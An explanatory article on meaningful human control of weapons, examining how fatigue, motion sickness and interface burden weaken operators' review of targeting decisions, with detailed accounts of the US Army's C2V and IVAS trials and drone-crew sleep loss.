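# Operator fatigue, interface burden and meaningful human control of weapons

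## What human control of a weapon asks of the operator

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a person has enough information, time, capacity and authority to decide on an attack. Diplomats, armies and campaigners have argued over the phrase since 2013, mostly about weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves. It also applies to armed drones, ship defences and software that recommends targets, which all come with the assurance that a person must approve what the system does or can stop it. That person is the operator, meaning anyone who watches, steers, approves or stops a weapon or a targeting system.

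Operators work shifts, lose sleep, get sick in moving vehicles and sometimes face more screens than they can read. An assurance of human control means something only if they can still do the job in that condition. If they cannot, they may be in control only in name, while the machine makes the decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers describe the operator's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds, selects and fires on a target. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The Reaper, an armed drone that a crew flies from the ground, works this way. In a parliamentary answer of November 2012, quoted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the British government said that its Reapers used weapons only when the flight crew commanded it. By then, those crews had fired 293 Hellfire missiles and dropped 52 laser-guided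 bombs.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Jan Maarten Schraagen describes its operation in *Bounded Autonomy*. The crew sets upper and lower limits for such things as speed and angle of approach, then switches the gun on. It then searches, detects, tracks and fires at whatever fits the limits, which could include a friendly aircraft. Sailors supervise it in real time and can disable it.

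If a tired crew's attention lapses, a Reaper launches no missile, but a Phalanx keeps firing at whatever fits its targeting criteria. Inattention is therefore the main danger for operators on the loop, like the Phalanx crew, while for operators in the loop, like the Reaper crew, the main danger is approving strikes by reflex.

The labels also guarantee less than they seem to. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with the US category of semi-autonomous weapons. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, that category includes fire-and-forget missiles and attacks on a whole formation of tanks, so long as an operator picked the target or the formation, and no one has to approve each tank. Decision support software sorts data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal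 decision to a person, so it puts a human in the loop by definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, nevertheless recommends that governments treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

### Where the phrase comes from

In April 2013, Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that campaigns on weapons law, published a paper responding to a promise by Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister. He had told the House of Lords a month earlier that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 compared this promise with a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to its supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that step could be entirely legal.

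A promise of human control alone rules out very little, because a person sets the parameters of every weapon's mission. Article 36 therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and set minimum requirements for it. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

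In November of that year, Article 36 argued in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for delegates at treaty talks in Geneva, that a person in or on the loop does not necessarily exercise meaningful control. Its example is someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. Article 36 (2014) asked states for an explicit legal requirement, and Article 36 (2016) described the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to structure the debate, not as its conclusion. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the organisation with putting the idea at the centre of discussion, though they note an earlier use in a 2001–2002 article on robotic warfare.

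Vagueness probably helped the phrase "meaningful human control" spread. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it was unclear whether a human had to control the weapon system, its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack.

The United States uses a different and slightly older phrase. Since November 2012, the Department of Defense has required designers of weapons with autonomous functions to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by commanders or operators. The department kept the wording when it revised the policy in January 2023, and a presidential memorandum ordered a further update in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning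 depends on the weapon and the setting. Judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision left the ambiguities of the 2012 text in place. A commentary in War on the Rocks defends the emphasis on judgment, arguing that talk of loops implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. In its account, the human's role is to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official maintains that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines a class of weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without further intervention.

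Requiring appropriate judgment and requiring control over an individual attack strain operators differently, mainly because they require decisions at different times. A commander can exercise appropriate judgment hours before launch, while rested and at a desk. Control over an individual attack places more of the burden on whoever is on duty when the attack takes place.

Article 36 discusses the SMArt 155, a shell that strikes the first object in its search area whose heat signature matches a programmed profile, and treats the size of that area and the length of the search as part of the commander's control. The Department of Defense requires displays and controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it does not require that the operator be rested.

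### Five conditions and the person they assume

A more exacting list comes from Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association that campaigns against autonomous weapons, and holds that a commander or operator should meet five necessary conditions:

1. full contextual and situational awareness of the target area at the moment of starting a specific attack;
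2. the ability to perceive and react to whatever has changed since the planning stage, for instance a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. active cognitive participation in the attack;
4. sufficient time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm may follow;
5. a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

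Every item on the list assumes an operator in a fit state, even the time and the abort switch, which look like matters of scheduling and equipment. Situational awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A display can supply the data, but the operator has to interpret it and keep that understanding up to date. To react to a change, the operator must still be paying attention, perhaps many hours into a watch. Active participation requires thought as well as carrying out the steps. Whether the time is sufficient depends on how fast the operator thinks, and a minute that is ample for a fresh operator may be too short for one who has been awake all night. The abort switch is useful only if the operator sees a reason to use it.

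Sharkey's argument for this is psychological. People reason in two ways: automatically, which is fast and suits practised tasks such as riding a bicycle, and deliberately, which is slow. Deliberate reasoning draws on attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it. The operator then falls back on automatic reasoning, which is poorly suited to judging targets. It leads people to settle ambiguities without noticing them, read intentions into events, accept suggestions uncritically and fail to notice when evidence is missing. For example, an operator may think people loading rakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or judge a man firing a rifle to be hostile without checking the surroundings and seeing that a wolf is hunting his goats.

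Sharkey therefore rejects both ordinary arrangements. He considers it unacceptable for a program to select a target for a human to approve, because people come to trust the machine's answer and stop looking for contrary information. He also rejects programs that give the human a short time to veto, because this leaves no time for doubt. A program that offers a list of targets could be acceptable, but only if the human deliberates about them and does not simply take the one at the top.

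Others find this too strict. Schraagen cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's argument that if every attack required full awareness of the target area and a quick way to call it off, armies would have to give up whole classes of precision-guided munitions and close-in defences, and more civilians might die as a result. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the stricter levels of control the default, because they want the human to serve as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, but they would let states agree on exceptions. A human veto might be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome.

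Schraagen agrees with Sharkey about people's limits but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Modern war is fast, and high workload, fatigue and stress impair decisions, so in Schraagen's view an operator's presence in or on the loop falls far short of meaningful human control. Schraagen would therefore place more of the control upstream, with the many people who plan, program and test. This seems right for a fixed and well-mapped target such as a building. It is much less convincing for targets that turn up during a mission, an objection Amoroso and Tamburrini raise against a similar Dutch proposal. The planners have not seen these targets, so someone on shift still has to judge them.

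### Kinds of strain

Strain is any physical or mental load that lowers an operator's performance. Physical strain includes fatigue and motion sickness. Fatigue is lowered performance caused by lost sleep, long duty or work at the wrong hour of the body clock. Motion sickness is nausea and disorientation caused by a mismatch between what a person sees and the motion the body feels, as when someone reads a screen in a moving vehicle.

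Other loads come from the work itself. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention that a task takes up. Interface burden is the added effort of using displays, controls and headsets, beyond making the decision. Information overload occurs when information arrives faster than a person can sort and use it. Too little activity can also be a problem. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals over time on watch, and it can affect even a well-rested operator.

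Two other terms describe how operators respond rather than the load on them. Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring alerts after many false or useless ones. Despite the name, a night's sleep does not cure it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. Rested people show it too, and whether strain makes it worse is an empirical question.

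When something goes wrong, the cause may be strain, faulty equipment, poor training or bad orders. A rough test is to ask whether an operator who was rested, well and not overloaded would have made the same mistake with the same information, training and orders. If so, strain did not cause it. Interface burden is harder to classify because it comes from the equipment but works through the person. A display that shows the wrong altitude is faulty, but one that shows the right altitude three menus down is a burden, because a crew with time to spare will find the number.

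### Three ways control can fail

An operator may approve a recommendation only because approval was requested, without checking for evidence against it, even if that evidence is one screen away. Article 36's example of a man with a fire button is the purest case of this kind of approval.

An operator may also think hard about a decision but misunderstand the situation, for example by mistaking a goatherd for a gunman or an airliner for a fighter. Taking more care does not help much, because careful reasoning from a false belief makes the operator more confident in the wrong answer. The mistake can start in a sensor, in a message from another unit or in the operator's own mind.

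The operator may also fail to notice a problem. For example, a friendly aircraft may drift inside the Phalanx's limits without anyone reaching for the switch. Strictly speaking, nobody has then made a decision that can be examined. This risk is characteristic of work on the loop, but it also occurs wherever a crew has to pick a threat out of a quiet or crowded display.

The three failures can look alike in an incident report, since each involves a human nominally in charge and a wrong result, but they need different fixes. An operator who does not check may need fewer cases or more time for each, while better displays do little for someone who has stopped reading them. One incident can also combine failures, as when a crew misses an update and then makes a decision based on a false picture of the situation. In that case, it makes sense to ask which failure came first, and what would have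 had to be different for the operator to stop the error.

### How to tell a rubber stamp from a review

A rubber stamp is an approval that the operator would have given whether the machine's recommendation was right or wrong. Article 36 (2015) had something similar in mind when it insisted that control be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Whether an approval is a rubber stamp depends on what the operator would have done in another case, which a series of approvals can show but a single one cannot.

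Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and compare four reviewers. (The figures for the random reviewer are averages.)

| Reviewer | Right ones approved, of 90 | Wrong ones approved, of 10 | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Catches one error in ten | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Rubber stamp | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90 |

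The approval rate is a poor measure of how well an operator reviews a machine's recommendations. If the machine is right 90 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 90 recommendations, and so does a reviewer who rejects 10 at random. A nearly useless reviewer might approve 99, only nine more. The rate also depends heavily on how good the machine is. With a machine that is right 99 times in 100, the perfect reviewer would approve 99 as well.

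A reviewer should be judged on whether they tell wrong recommendations from right ones and stop the wrong ones. A simple measure is the share of right recommendations approved minus the share of wrong recommendations approved. A perfect reviewer scores 1 − 0 = 1. A reviewer who approves every right recommendation but catches only one error in ten scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A reviewer who approves everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one who approves 90% of recommendations at random scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

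To work this out, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong. Trainers can ensure that by planting errors in an exercise. In a war, people often find out late or never, and a headquarters that counts only approvals will see 99 for every 100 recommendations and may well conclude that the machine is excellent.

### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that strain hollows out human control runs as follows:

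1. Control needs capacity. An operator who cannot take in the situation, weigh it and act in time does not control the attack, whatever buttons are within reach.
2. Strain in real operations lowers that capacity.
3. Operators with lowered capacity fail to stop errors that they would otherwise have stopped.
4. The institutions that rely on these operators do not notice, and go on counting the approval as control.

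If all of this holds, some attacks that governments describe as under human control would not count as such for Article 36 or Sharkey. But each step is open to challenge. Anyone who locates control in planning, as Schraagen largely does, will worry less about the operator's condition. Crews may compensate for strain by slowing down, rotating or checking one another, so that their performance drops less than their comfort. Errors that seem due to exhaustion may come from a radar or from the rules the crew had to follow. Institutions do sometimes notice strain, and some of the best evidence on it comes from armies that set out to find it. The argument depends most on the claim that strained operators let through errors they would otherwise have stopped. That claim is also the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing strained and unstrained operators facing the same decision, and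 an accident provides evidence about only one of them.

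## Motion sickness in two US Army field trials

A field trial can compare the same soldiers doing the same tasks with and without the strain. In two US Army trials, many of the soldiers fell ill. In one, which the Army reported in 1999, soldiers worked at computers inside a closed armoured vehicle. In the other, in 2022, an infantry company went on exercises wearing headsets that displayed maps and sensor images in front of their eyes. The Army was testing whether the equipment was fit to use, not studying human control of weapons, but soldiers would have had to use these screens and headsets to make decisions in combat.

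### How screens and headsets make people sick

The leading explanation of motion sickness is sensory conflict. The brain works out how the body is moving from the eyes, the vestibular system of the inner ear, and receptors in the joints, tendons and muscles. These sources usually agree, and the brain learns to expect certain combinations of signals. *Motion Sickness Literature Search* (Burcham, 2002), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, summarises the psychologist James Reason's theory that people get sick when the signals match neither one another nor what the brain expects.

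Eyes and inner ear can disagree in three ways.

| Conflict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Both signal motion, but not the same motion | Looking out of a side window; turning the head while wearing optics that distort the view |
| The eyes signal motion and the body feels none | Sitting in a fixed simulator with a moving picture |
| The body feels motion and the eyes see none | Reading a map in a moving vehicle; riding in a vehicle without windows |

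A soldier at a screen in a closed vehicle feels motion without seeing it, the conflict in the bottom row, for two reasons: there is no window, and the screen moves with the seat. A headset can produce the conflict in the top row if its picture lags or distorts as the head turns. A Ukrainian drone pilot's goggles produce the conflict in the middle row because they show the drone's view in flight while the pilot sits still.

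There is good evidence that the inner ear is involved in motion sickness. Over ten years of study, people whose inner ears no longer worked never became motion sick, whatever the researchers exposed them to. A slow heave of about one cycle every five seconds (0.2 Hz) causes the most sickness, which almost disappears above 0.6 Hz. The psychologist Lucy Yardley objected in 1992 that most experiments controlled or ignored what people choose to do with their heads and eyes, which may matter more than anything the experimenters varied. Her objection is one reason to give weight to trials in which soldiers do something like their real work.

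Head-worn displays can cause sickness even when the wearer is not travelling. *Motion Sickness Literature Review* (Burcham, 2019) describes an experiment in which nine people flew a simulated aircraft in a virtual reality headset, once on land and once aboard a ship in calm seas. Their sickness scores rose in both places, and the ship's motion made no significant difference. In another experiment, a wider virtual view caused more nausea than a narrow one.

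Besides nausea, motion brings on what researchers call the sopite syndrome, which includes yawning, drowsiness, headaches and, in bad cases, indifference to one's own fate. According to Burcham, these symptoms regularly go unnoticed. They are a particular worry for operators on the loop because, unlike someone about to vomit, someone who has become drowsy and indifferent may not realize that something is wrong or think to ask for relief.

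Most people adapt if the exposure goes on long enough, as the brain learns the new combinations of signals. About 5% never do.

### The Command and Control Vehicle

During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's field headquarters could not keep up with the advancing troops. *Soldier Performance Issues in C2 “On the Move”* (Hill and Tauson, 2005) describes the Army's response, the Command and Control Vehicle (C2V), a tracked armoured vehicle with four computer workstations in a rear compartment. Staff were to run the battle from there while the vehicle moved. Some of them got sick in early testing, so the Army Research Laboratory set up a larger trial with NASA, which had developed methods for monitoring astronauts.

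Cowings, Toscano and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of the Command and Control Vehicle (C2V) Operational Environment*, tested 16 men and eight women aged 18 to 34 who had little experience of tracked vehicles. The soldiers spent two days in a classroom learning the tests and 12 days in the field, with a day's rest between rides. The Army hoped to find out whether a different seating arrangement would help, so each soldier was scheduled to ride once in each of the four seats of three vehicles. In one vehicle, all four seats faced forward. In the other two, the front seat faced forward and the remaining three were turned, by 20 degrees in one vehicle and 90 degrees in the other.

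Each ride lasted about four hours. The vehicle stayed parked for the first 15 to 20 minutes, then made four drives of roughly 40 minutes each over secondary roads and tank trails, with a halt of 15 to 20 minutes after each drive. The soldiers took a set of computer tests six times: once while parked, twice during drives and three times at halts. Between tests, they read maps and did other tasks that simulated a crew's normal work.

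The battery had seven parts. Soldiers reacted to a box lighting up, matched symbols to numbers, compared two patterns of asterisks, tapped keys with each hand, judged whether sentences correctly described the order of letters, and identified which hand of a rotated figure held a matching pattern. They also rated their symptoms and mood at the same sessions.

All 24 soldiers reported symptoms. Drowsiness was the most common, at 60% to 70% depending on the vehicle, followed by headache (40% to 56%), unusual warmth (40% to 45%) and nausea (35% to 42%). About 15% vomited, usually the same people repeatedly, and one soldier left the trial because of severe, persistent symptoms. Staff who rode along saw 16 of the 24 soldiers fall asleep between tasks, 37 times in total.

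Averaged over all their rides, 55% of the soldiers had moderate to severe sickness. This figure depends heavily on drowsiness, because the scale gives eight points for severe drowsiness, the same as for severe nausea, and counts anyone with eight points as severely ill, even if they are otherwise well. That is a reasonable way to assess operators, but most readers probably don't expect "moderate to severe motion sickness" to include someone who is only sleepy.

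Lack of sleep does not explain the drowsiness well. In most seats, drowsiness doubled or tripled once the vehicle started moving, and drowsiness at the start of a ride was unrelated to how long the soldier had slept the night before.

Stopping the vehicle did not relieve the symptoms. In two of the layouts, the soldiers felt about as bad at halts as they did while moving, and in the vehicle with seats at 20 degrees they felt worse at halts. But their test scores partly recovered when the vehicle stopped.

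Seat layout made no significant difference to sickness. Combined scores on the performance tests were significantly lower while driving than while parked in the two vehicles with turned seats, but not in the one where everybody faced forward. Cowings and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that facing forward is better. The vehicle with seats at 90 degrees also arrived more than halfway through the trial, when the soldiers had had much more practice at the tests, so its scores are hard to compare with those from the other two.

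### What the blood-alcohol figures mean

The trial's best-known result compares the soldiers to drunk drivers. Cowings and colleagues averaged each soldier's scores from the last classroom session and a final session after the field tests, then calculated how far the soldier's scores in the vehicle fell below that baseline. An earlier experiment had given people versions of the same tests at blood alcohol levels from zero to 0.15%. The researchers fitted lines to those results to convert a drop in score into the alcohol level associated with a similar drop. A fall of about 10% corresponds to roughly 0.08%, the legal limit for drivers in most US states at the time.

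The abstract reports that 35% of soldiers were at or above 0.08% on the move and 22% at halts. The executive summary reports eight soldiers at or above that level on the move in a trial of 24, which is 33%. The figures agree if the soldier who left is excluded, since eight of the remaining 23 is 35% and five of 23 is 22%. The table below uses the individual results that Cowings and colleagues published for these 23 soldiers.

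| Condition | Average change from baseline | At or above 0.025% | At or above 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | about −1% | 10 | 3 |
| Moving | about −8% | 19 | 8 |
| Short halt | about −5% | 15 | 5 |

The lower threshold, 0.025%, is the level at which an earlier study had found pilots making significantly more errors.

Three soldiers were over the drink-driving limit before the vehicle moved and were also over it on the road, so driving put only five of the eight over the limit. But the parked results may themselves be an effect of motion. Soldiers reported more symptoms in the parked vehicle as the days went by, and the researchers suspect that some had come to associate the compartment with being ill. If so, repeated exposure made these soldiers worse instead of helping them adapt.

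Soldiers' scores also varied widely around the average. One soldier's scores fell by 33% on the move, equivalent to 0.21%. Three others scored above their baselines while the vehicle drove over tank trails.

It is harder to say how much of the drop was due to sickness, because vibration could also have caused it. The C2V shook mostly at around 5 Hz, which is far too fast to cause sickness but lies in the band that, according to Hill and Tauson, greatly disrupts human performance. Vibration could well explain the poorer tapping scores, since it shook the soldiers' hands. It cannot explain the whole drop, because the soldiers were still about 5% below baseline at a halt, when the shaking had stopped.

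Some of the decline might also have come from the length and tedium of the session, because the parked test always came first and nobody sat in a parked vehicle for four hours as a control. But the tests at halts came later in the ride, on average, than the tests on the move, and scores at halts were better, so something about the motion itself was lowering scores.

Short sleep and interrupted naps probably contributed as well. The soldiers averaged 6.3 hours of sleep a night, 1.4 hours less than is usual for their age, and a person woken from a nap can perform badly for half an hour or more. The trial's worst result came from a soldier who had slept for an hour and a half and then scored 33.5% below baseline on a ride, equivalent to 0.22%. The average on the move was about 10% below baseline. This is only one case, but it suggests that lost sleep and motion together can be much worse than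 motion alone.

The conversion to alcohol is the least reliable part of the results. It relies on an older version of the tests that ran on different computers, and the trial had no placebo group. The soldiers also took the test battery between 31 and 86 times, and some were still improving at the end, which makes the baseline uncertain. The percentages are therefore better evidence than the comparison with drinking, and they are serious even without it. Other studies found similar problems. Hill and Tauson report that soldiers in a modified M113, an older armoured carrier, were 7% to 46% less accurate and 7% to 40% slower at mental tasks on the move. When Marines worked at computers in a moving amphibious vehicle, 74% reported moderate to severe sickness. Burcham describes a Canadian survey of an enclosed armoured vehicle in which the most common complaints were drowsiness, warmth and headache,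 as in the C2V.

One soldier's results in the C2V trial are relevant to any plan that relies on operators to report when they are unfit. The soldier reported only slight symptoms but scored about 21% below baseline on the move, the second-worst average in the group. The soldier's heart rate and skin temperature resembled those of severely sick people. Cowings and colleagues think the soldier either filled in the questionnaire wrongly or did not notice being ill.

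### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, was a headset that Microsoft adapted for the Army from its HoloLens goggles. The wearer looked through a transparent display that could show maps, the positions of other soldiers, and thermal and low-light images. It could also show the view from the wearer's rifle sight, so the wearer could aim without putting an eye to the weapon. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 infantry soldiers with it.

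Roque reported in *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds* that soldiers had already suffered headaches, nausea and neck strain in earlier tests. Before the main trial, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) pressed the Army to define specific, measurable levels of user acceptance. The Army wanted to promise only to "explain" them, and the two had not agreed when the office published its report.

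The main trial took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. An infantry company ran two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment, which included ordinary night-vision goggles. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with both sets of equipment. They shot individually from fixed positions on one range, moved in pairs on another and moved in squads on the last. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks weapons independently of the services that buy them, approved the plan and sent observers.

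According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the company accomplished its missions more successfully with its existing equipment than with the headset. On the range for pairs, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom from a list that included disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headache, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision.

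Soldiers also said they disliked the headset partly because they could not tell friend from foe. Of the results, this complaint bears most directly on control of a weapon, but DOT&E's public summary gives no count of how often soldiers confused the two, with or without IVAS.

Bloomberg (2022), which obtained a summary of the unpublished test report, wrote that more than 80% of those who experienced discomfort had symptoms within three hours. C4ISRNET repeated the figure with the same qualification. The figure covers only wearers who experienced discomfort, not all wearers. If they are the same majority that DOT&E mentions, more than 40% of all wearers had symptoms within three hours (more than 80% of more than 50%). That is still a very poor result for a device that soldiers were supposed to use on a three-day mission.

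The effects of strain are much harder to isolate in the IVAS trial than in the C2V trial. Soldiers in the C2V used the same screens parked and moving, but in the IVAS trial the equipment changed. The headset had poor low-light sensors, a poor display, a narrow view and too many breakdowns. A healthy soldier who cannot make out a target in the dark will also shoot late and miss. Faulty equipment surely caused some of the lost hits, and perhaps interface burden and sickness caused others, but the published results offer no way to tell how many each caused.

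C4ISRNET reported that the Pentagon's testing chief, Nickolas Guertin, also saw benefits in the trial, crediting the latest model with better navigation and coordination of unit movements. A year later, DOT&E said it could not determine how effective the system was in operations because the trial version was not representative of what a factory would produce.

### Ten thousand headsets in storage

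The Army accepted about 10,000 headsets anyway, split between the version from the trial and one with a better low-light sensor. It hoped a redesign, version 1.2, would do better. The redesign also narrowed the field of view from 70 to 60 degrees. If the virtual reality experiments apply to these headsets, the narrower view might have reduced nausea, but soldiers had already complained that they could not see enough to the sides.

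The Army never ran a full test of the redesign. In 2024, DOT&E reported only internal events, including one with two infantry squads. The Army had scheduled an operational assessment for April 2025 but cancelled it that month, according to DOT&E, as it transferred the contract from Microsoft to the weapons company Anduril and dropped plans to produce any version of IVAS.

The programme cost an estimated $1.8 billion, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) reports that the nearly 10,000 headsets are obsolete and will stay in storage. It cites an Army evaluation in which soldiers found them difficult to wear and no better than existing equipment. GAO also found that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the poor performance in low light or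 the weight on the helmet. The Army had paid for thousands of units of the second version without testing it in operational conditions.

The successor to IVAS is called Soldier Borne Mission Command. The Army has awarded contracts for it worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to a start-up called Rivet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). Four hundred of the old version 1.2 headsets will be used to inform the design, and GAO expects brigades to try them and give continuous feedback. Rivet's chief executive told Terrill that the company had delivered 70 prototypes by October (*Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, 2026).

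There is little evidence yet on whether the new devices make their wearers sick. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 briefing has no symptom figures for them and suggests that Congress ask for the results of user tests or require such tests. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program* reports that members of the House Armed Services Committee have asked for a GAO report on the programme to avoid repeating the mistakes of IVAS. The most useful thing the GAO report could include is a count of symptoms by hour of wear for everyone who wore the device, not only those who complained.

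### From test scores to decisions about attacks

Nobody in either trial had to approve or stop an attack that a machine had proposed. The C2V soldiers matched symbols and tapped keys. The IVAS soldiers fired weapons, which is closer to that task, but they chose their own targets on a range, and the published measures are hits and speed.

One task in the C2V battery resembles an operator's work. Cowings and colleagues liken its comparison of asterisk patterns to noticing changes on a radar screen or a map. It was the only one of the seven tests on which driving made no significant difference. Performance at judging sentences, a small exercise in logic, got significantly worse. Motion may still impair radar operators, since comparing two patterns for 75 seconds is very different from watching a quiet display for six hours. But the result is a reason not to apply the drink-driving comparison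 to every part of the job.

The scores on most of the mental tests also don't show whether a soldier became slower or less accurate. Each score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones within a fixed time, so a soldier who slowed down and made no mistakes could lose as many points as one who kept up the pace and guessed. If a weapon needs an operator in the loop to approve each attack, a slow operator takes longer but still catches errors, while one who guesses has begun to approve attacks without checking them. Slowness can be just as dangerous as guessing for an operator on the loop, who has to step in to stop an attack.

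A fairly simple experiment could settle this. Soldiers could review a list of recommended targets with planted errors, once in a parked vehicle and once while it is moving, and researchers could count the wrong targets they let through each time.

### Robots controlled from a moving vehicle

The question is becoming more pressing because armies want soldiers to control other machines while on the move. Burcham noted in 2002 that the Army's planned combat vehicles would seat the crew deep inside the hull, with cameras and displays instead of windows. The Congressional Research Service lists flying very small reconnaissance drones as a possible use of the new headset. Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones.

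Sensory conflict theory gives a reason to expect motion sickness in soldiers who steer a robot from a moving vehicle. Soldiers in the C2V felt motion while looking at a mostly still screen, but a soldier steering a robot may feel the vehicle turn left while the robot's video shows a turn to the right, so the eyes and inner ear signal opposite turns. In 2005, Hill and Tauson raised the possibility that watching one motion while feeling another would affect performance, and listed it as a question that still needed research.

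In the most similar experiment that Burcham describes, 12 people drove a car around a closed circuit using a camera that followed their head movements. The drivers' average score on a sickness questionnaire was 17.7 when the camera could turn and nod but not tilt sideways with the head, and 8.4 when it could also tilt. Showing the picture in stereo made no difference. These drivers were inside the vehicle, so what they saw and felt came from the same motion. Someone controlling a separate robot would not have that advantage, even if the camera matched their head movements.

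Letting software steer, as Rivet proposes, might reduce the sickness, since the soldier would no longer have to watch a moving picture all the time. But the soldier would then be supervising the machine instead of controlling it, and drowsiness is likely to impair supervision more.

### What reduces the sickness

The camera experiment is one of the clearer cases of a remedy with a measured effect, though the group was small and the researchers tested the two kinds of camera on separate days. Most of the other remedies suit passengers better than operators. A clear view of the road or the horizon helps, but there are good reasons to keep an armoured vehicle closed. Shutting the eyes also helps, but an operator who has to watch a screen can't do that. Canadian researchers found during the Second World War that holding the head still reduced sickness. A headrest could steady an operator's head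 at a workstation, as long as the operator did not have to keep turning between displays.

A suspension that steadies operators' hands may worsen their motion sickness. Burcham relays a warning to engineers that converting fast shaking into slow heaving can shift the motion towards 0.2 Hz, the worst frequency for sickness.

Drugs offer some protection, but none works in all conditions. In a laboratory experiment on training, people became significantly more tolerant of moving images after ten sessions of cognitive therapy, with or without gradual exposure to the motion. Cowings has developed a method of training people to control bodily responses such as heart rate, and Hill and Tauson report that it worked better than some drugs against motion sickness in space travel. It is not known whether the method would work for soldiers in ground vehicles. Cowings also led the C2V trial and recommended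 the method there, so an independent test would be welcome.

The remaining option is to choose operators who do not get sick. The C2V results suggest that this could work, since a few soldiers did as well on tank trails as in the classroom. Hill and Tauson point out that the Army would need a reliable way to predict who copes, and would lose flexibility in whom it could assign. A symptom questionnaire would not be enough, because the soldier who felt only slightly ill but scored 21% below baseline would have passed it. The Army would have to test candidates while they worked at their screens in a vehicle on a rough road.

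## Long shifts and too much information in drone crews

US drone crews work in shifts around the clock because a drone can stay in the air longer than any crew can stay alert. This schedule strains them, as does the number of screens, chat windows and radio channels they have to follow. Air Force surveys show that many of these crews are exhausted, but it is much harder to connect exhaustion or overload to a particular wrongful strike. In the best-documented case, a February 2010 attack on civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, the crew's conviction that it was watching the enemy probably did more harm than exhaustion or overload.

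### What lost sleep does to attention

Sleep researchers often use a dull ten-minute exercise called the psychomotor vigilance test. As *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* describes it, a counter appears on a screen at random intervals of one to nine seconds, and the person stops it by pressing a button as fast as possible. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The test requires no decision, so it measures attention rather than reasoning.

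In *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation*, 18 people took the same test after normal sleep and after partial sleep deprivation. With less sleep, their average reaction time rose from 336 to 375 milliseconds, their accuracy fell from 99% to 97%, and they had 6.7% more lapses. The extra 39 milliseconds makes no difference to someone who watches a road for four hours. The lapses are more worrying because they suggest that attention has drifted, and an operator whose attention drifts may miss a child who is visible beside a vehicle for only a few seconds.

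Studies differ on how long impairment lasts after a night without sleep. In *Recovery sleep after total sleep deprivation*, people who had stayed up all night missed more signals the next morning than people who had slept, but they were back to their usual level by the afternoon, even if they had not napped. One explanation is that the body clock raises alertness during the day whether or not a person has slept. But *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, which tested people at 08:00, 12:30 and 16:30 after a night awake, found that lapses increased and did not vary with the time of day.

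That experiment also compared several mental abilities, and sleep loss affected simple attention most. This is only mildly reassuring about judgment, because an operator who misses part of a scene has less information to judge by, and none of the tests resembled deciding whether a blurred figure is a boy or a man, or giving up a first impression after hours of acting on it.

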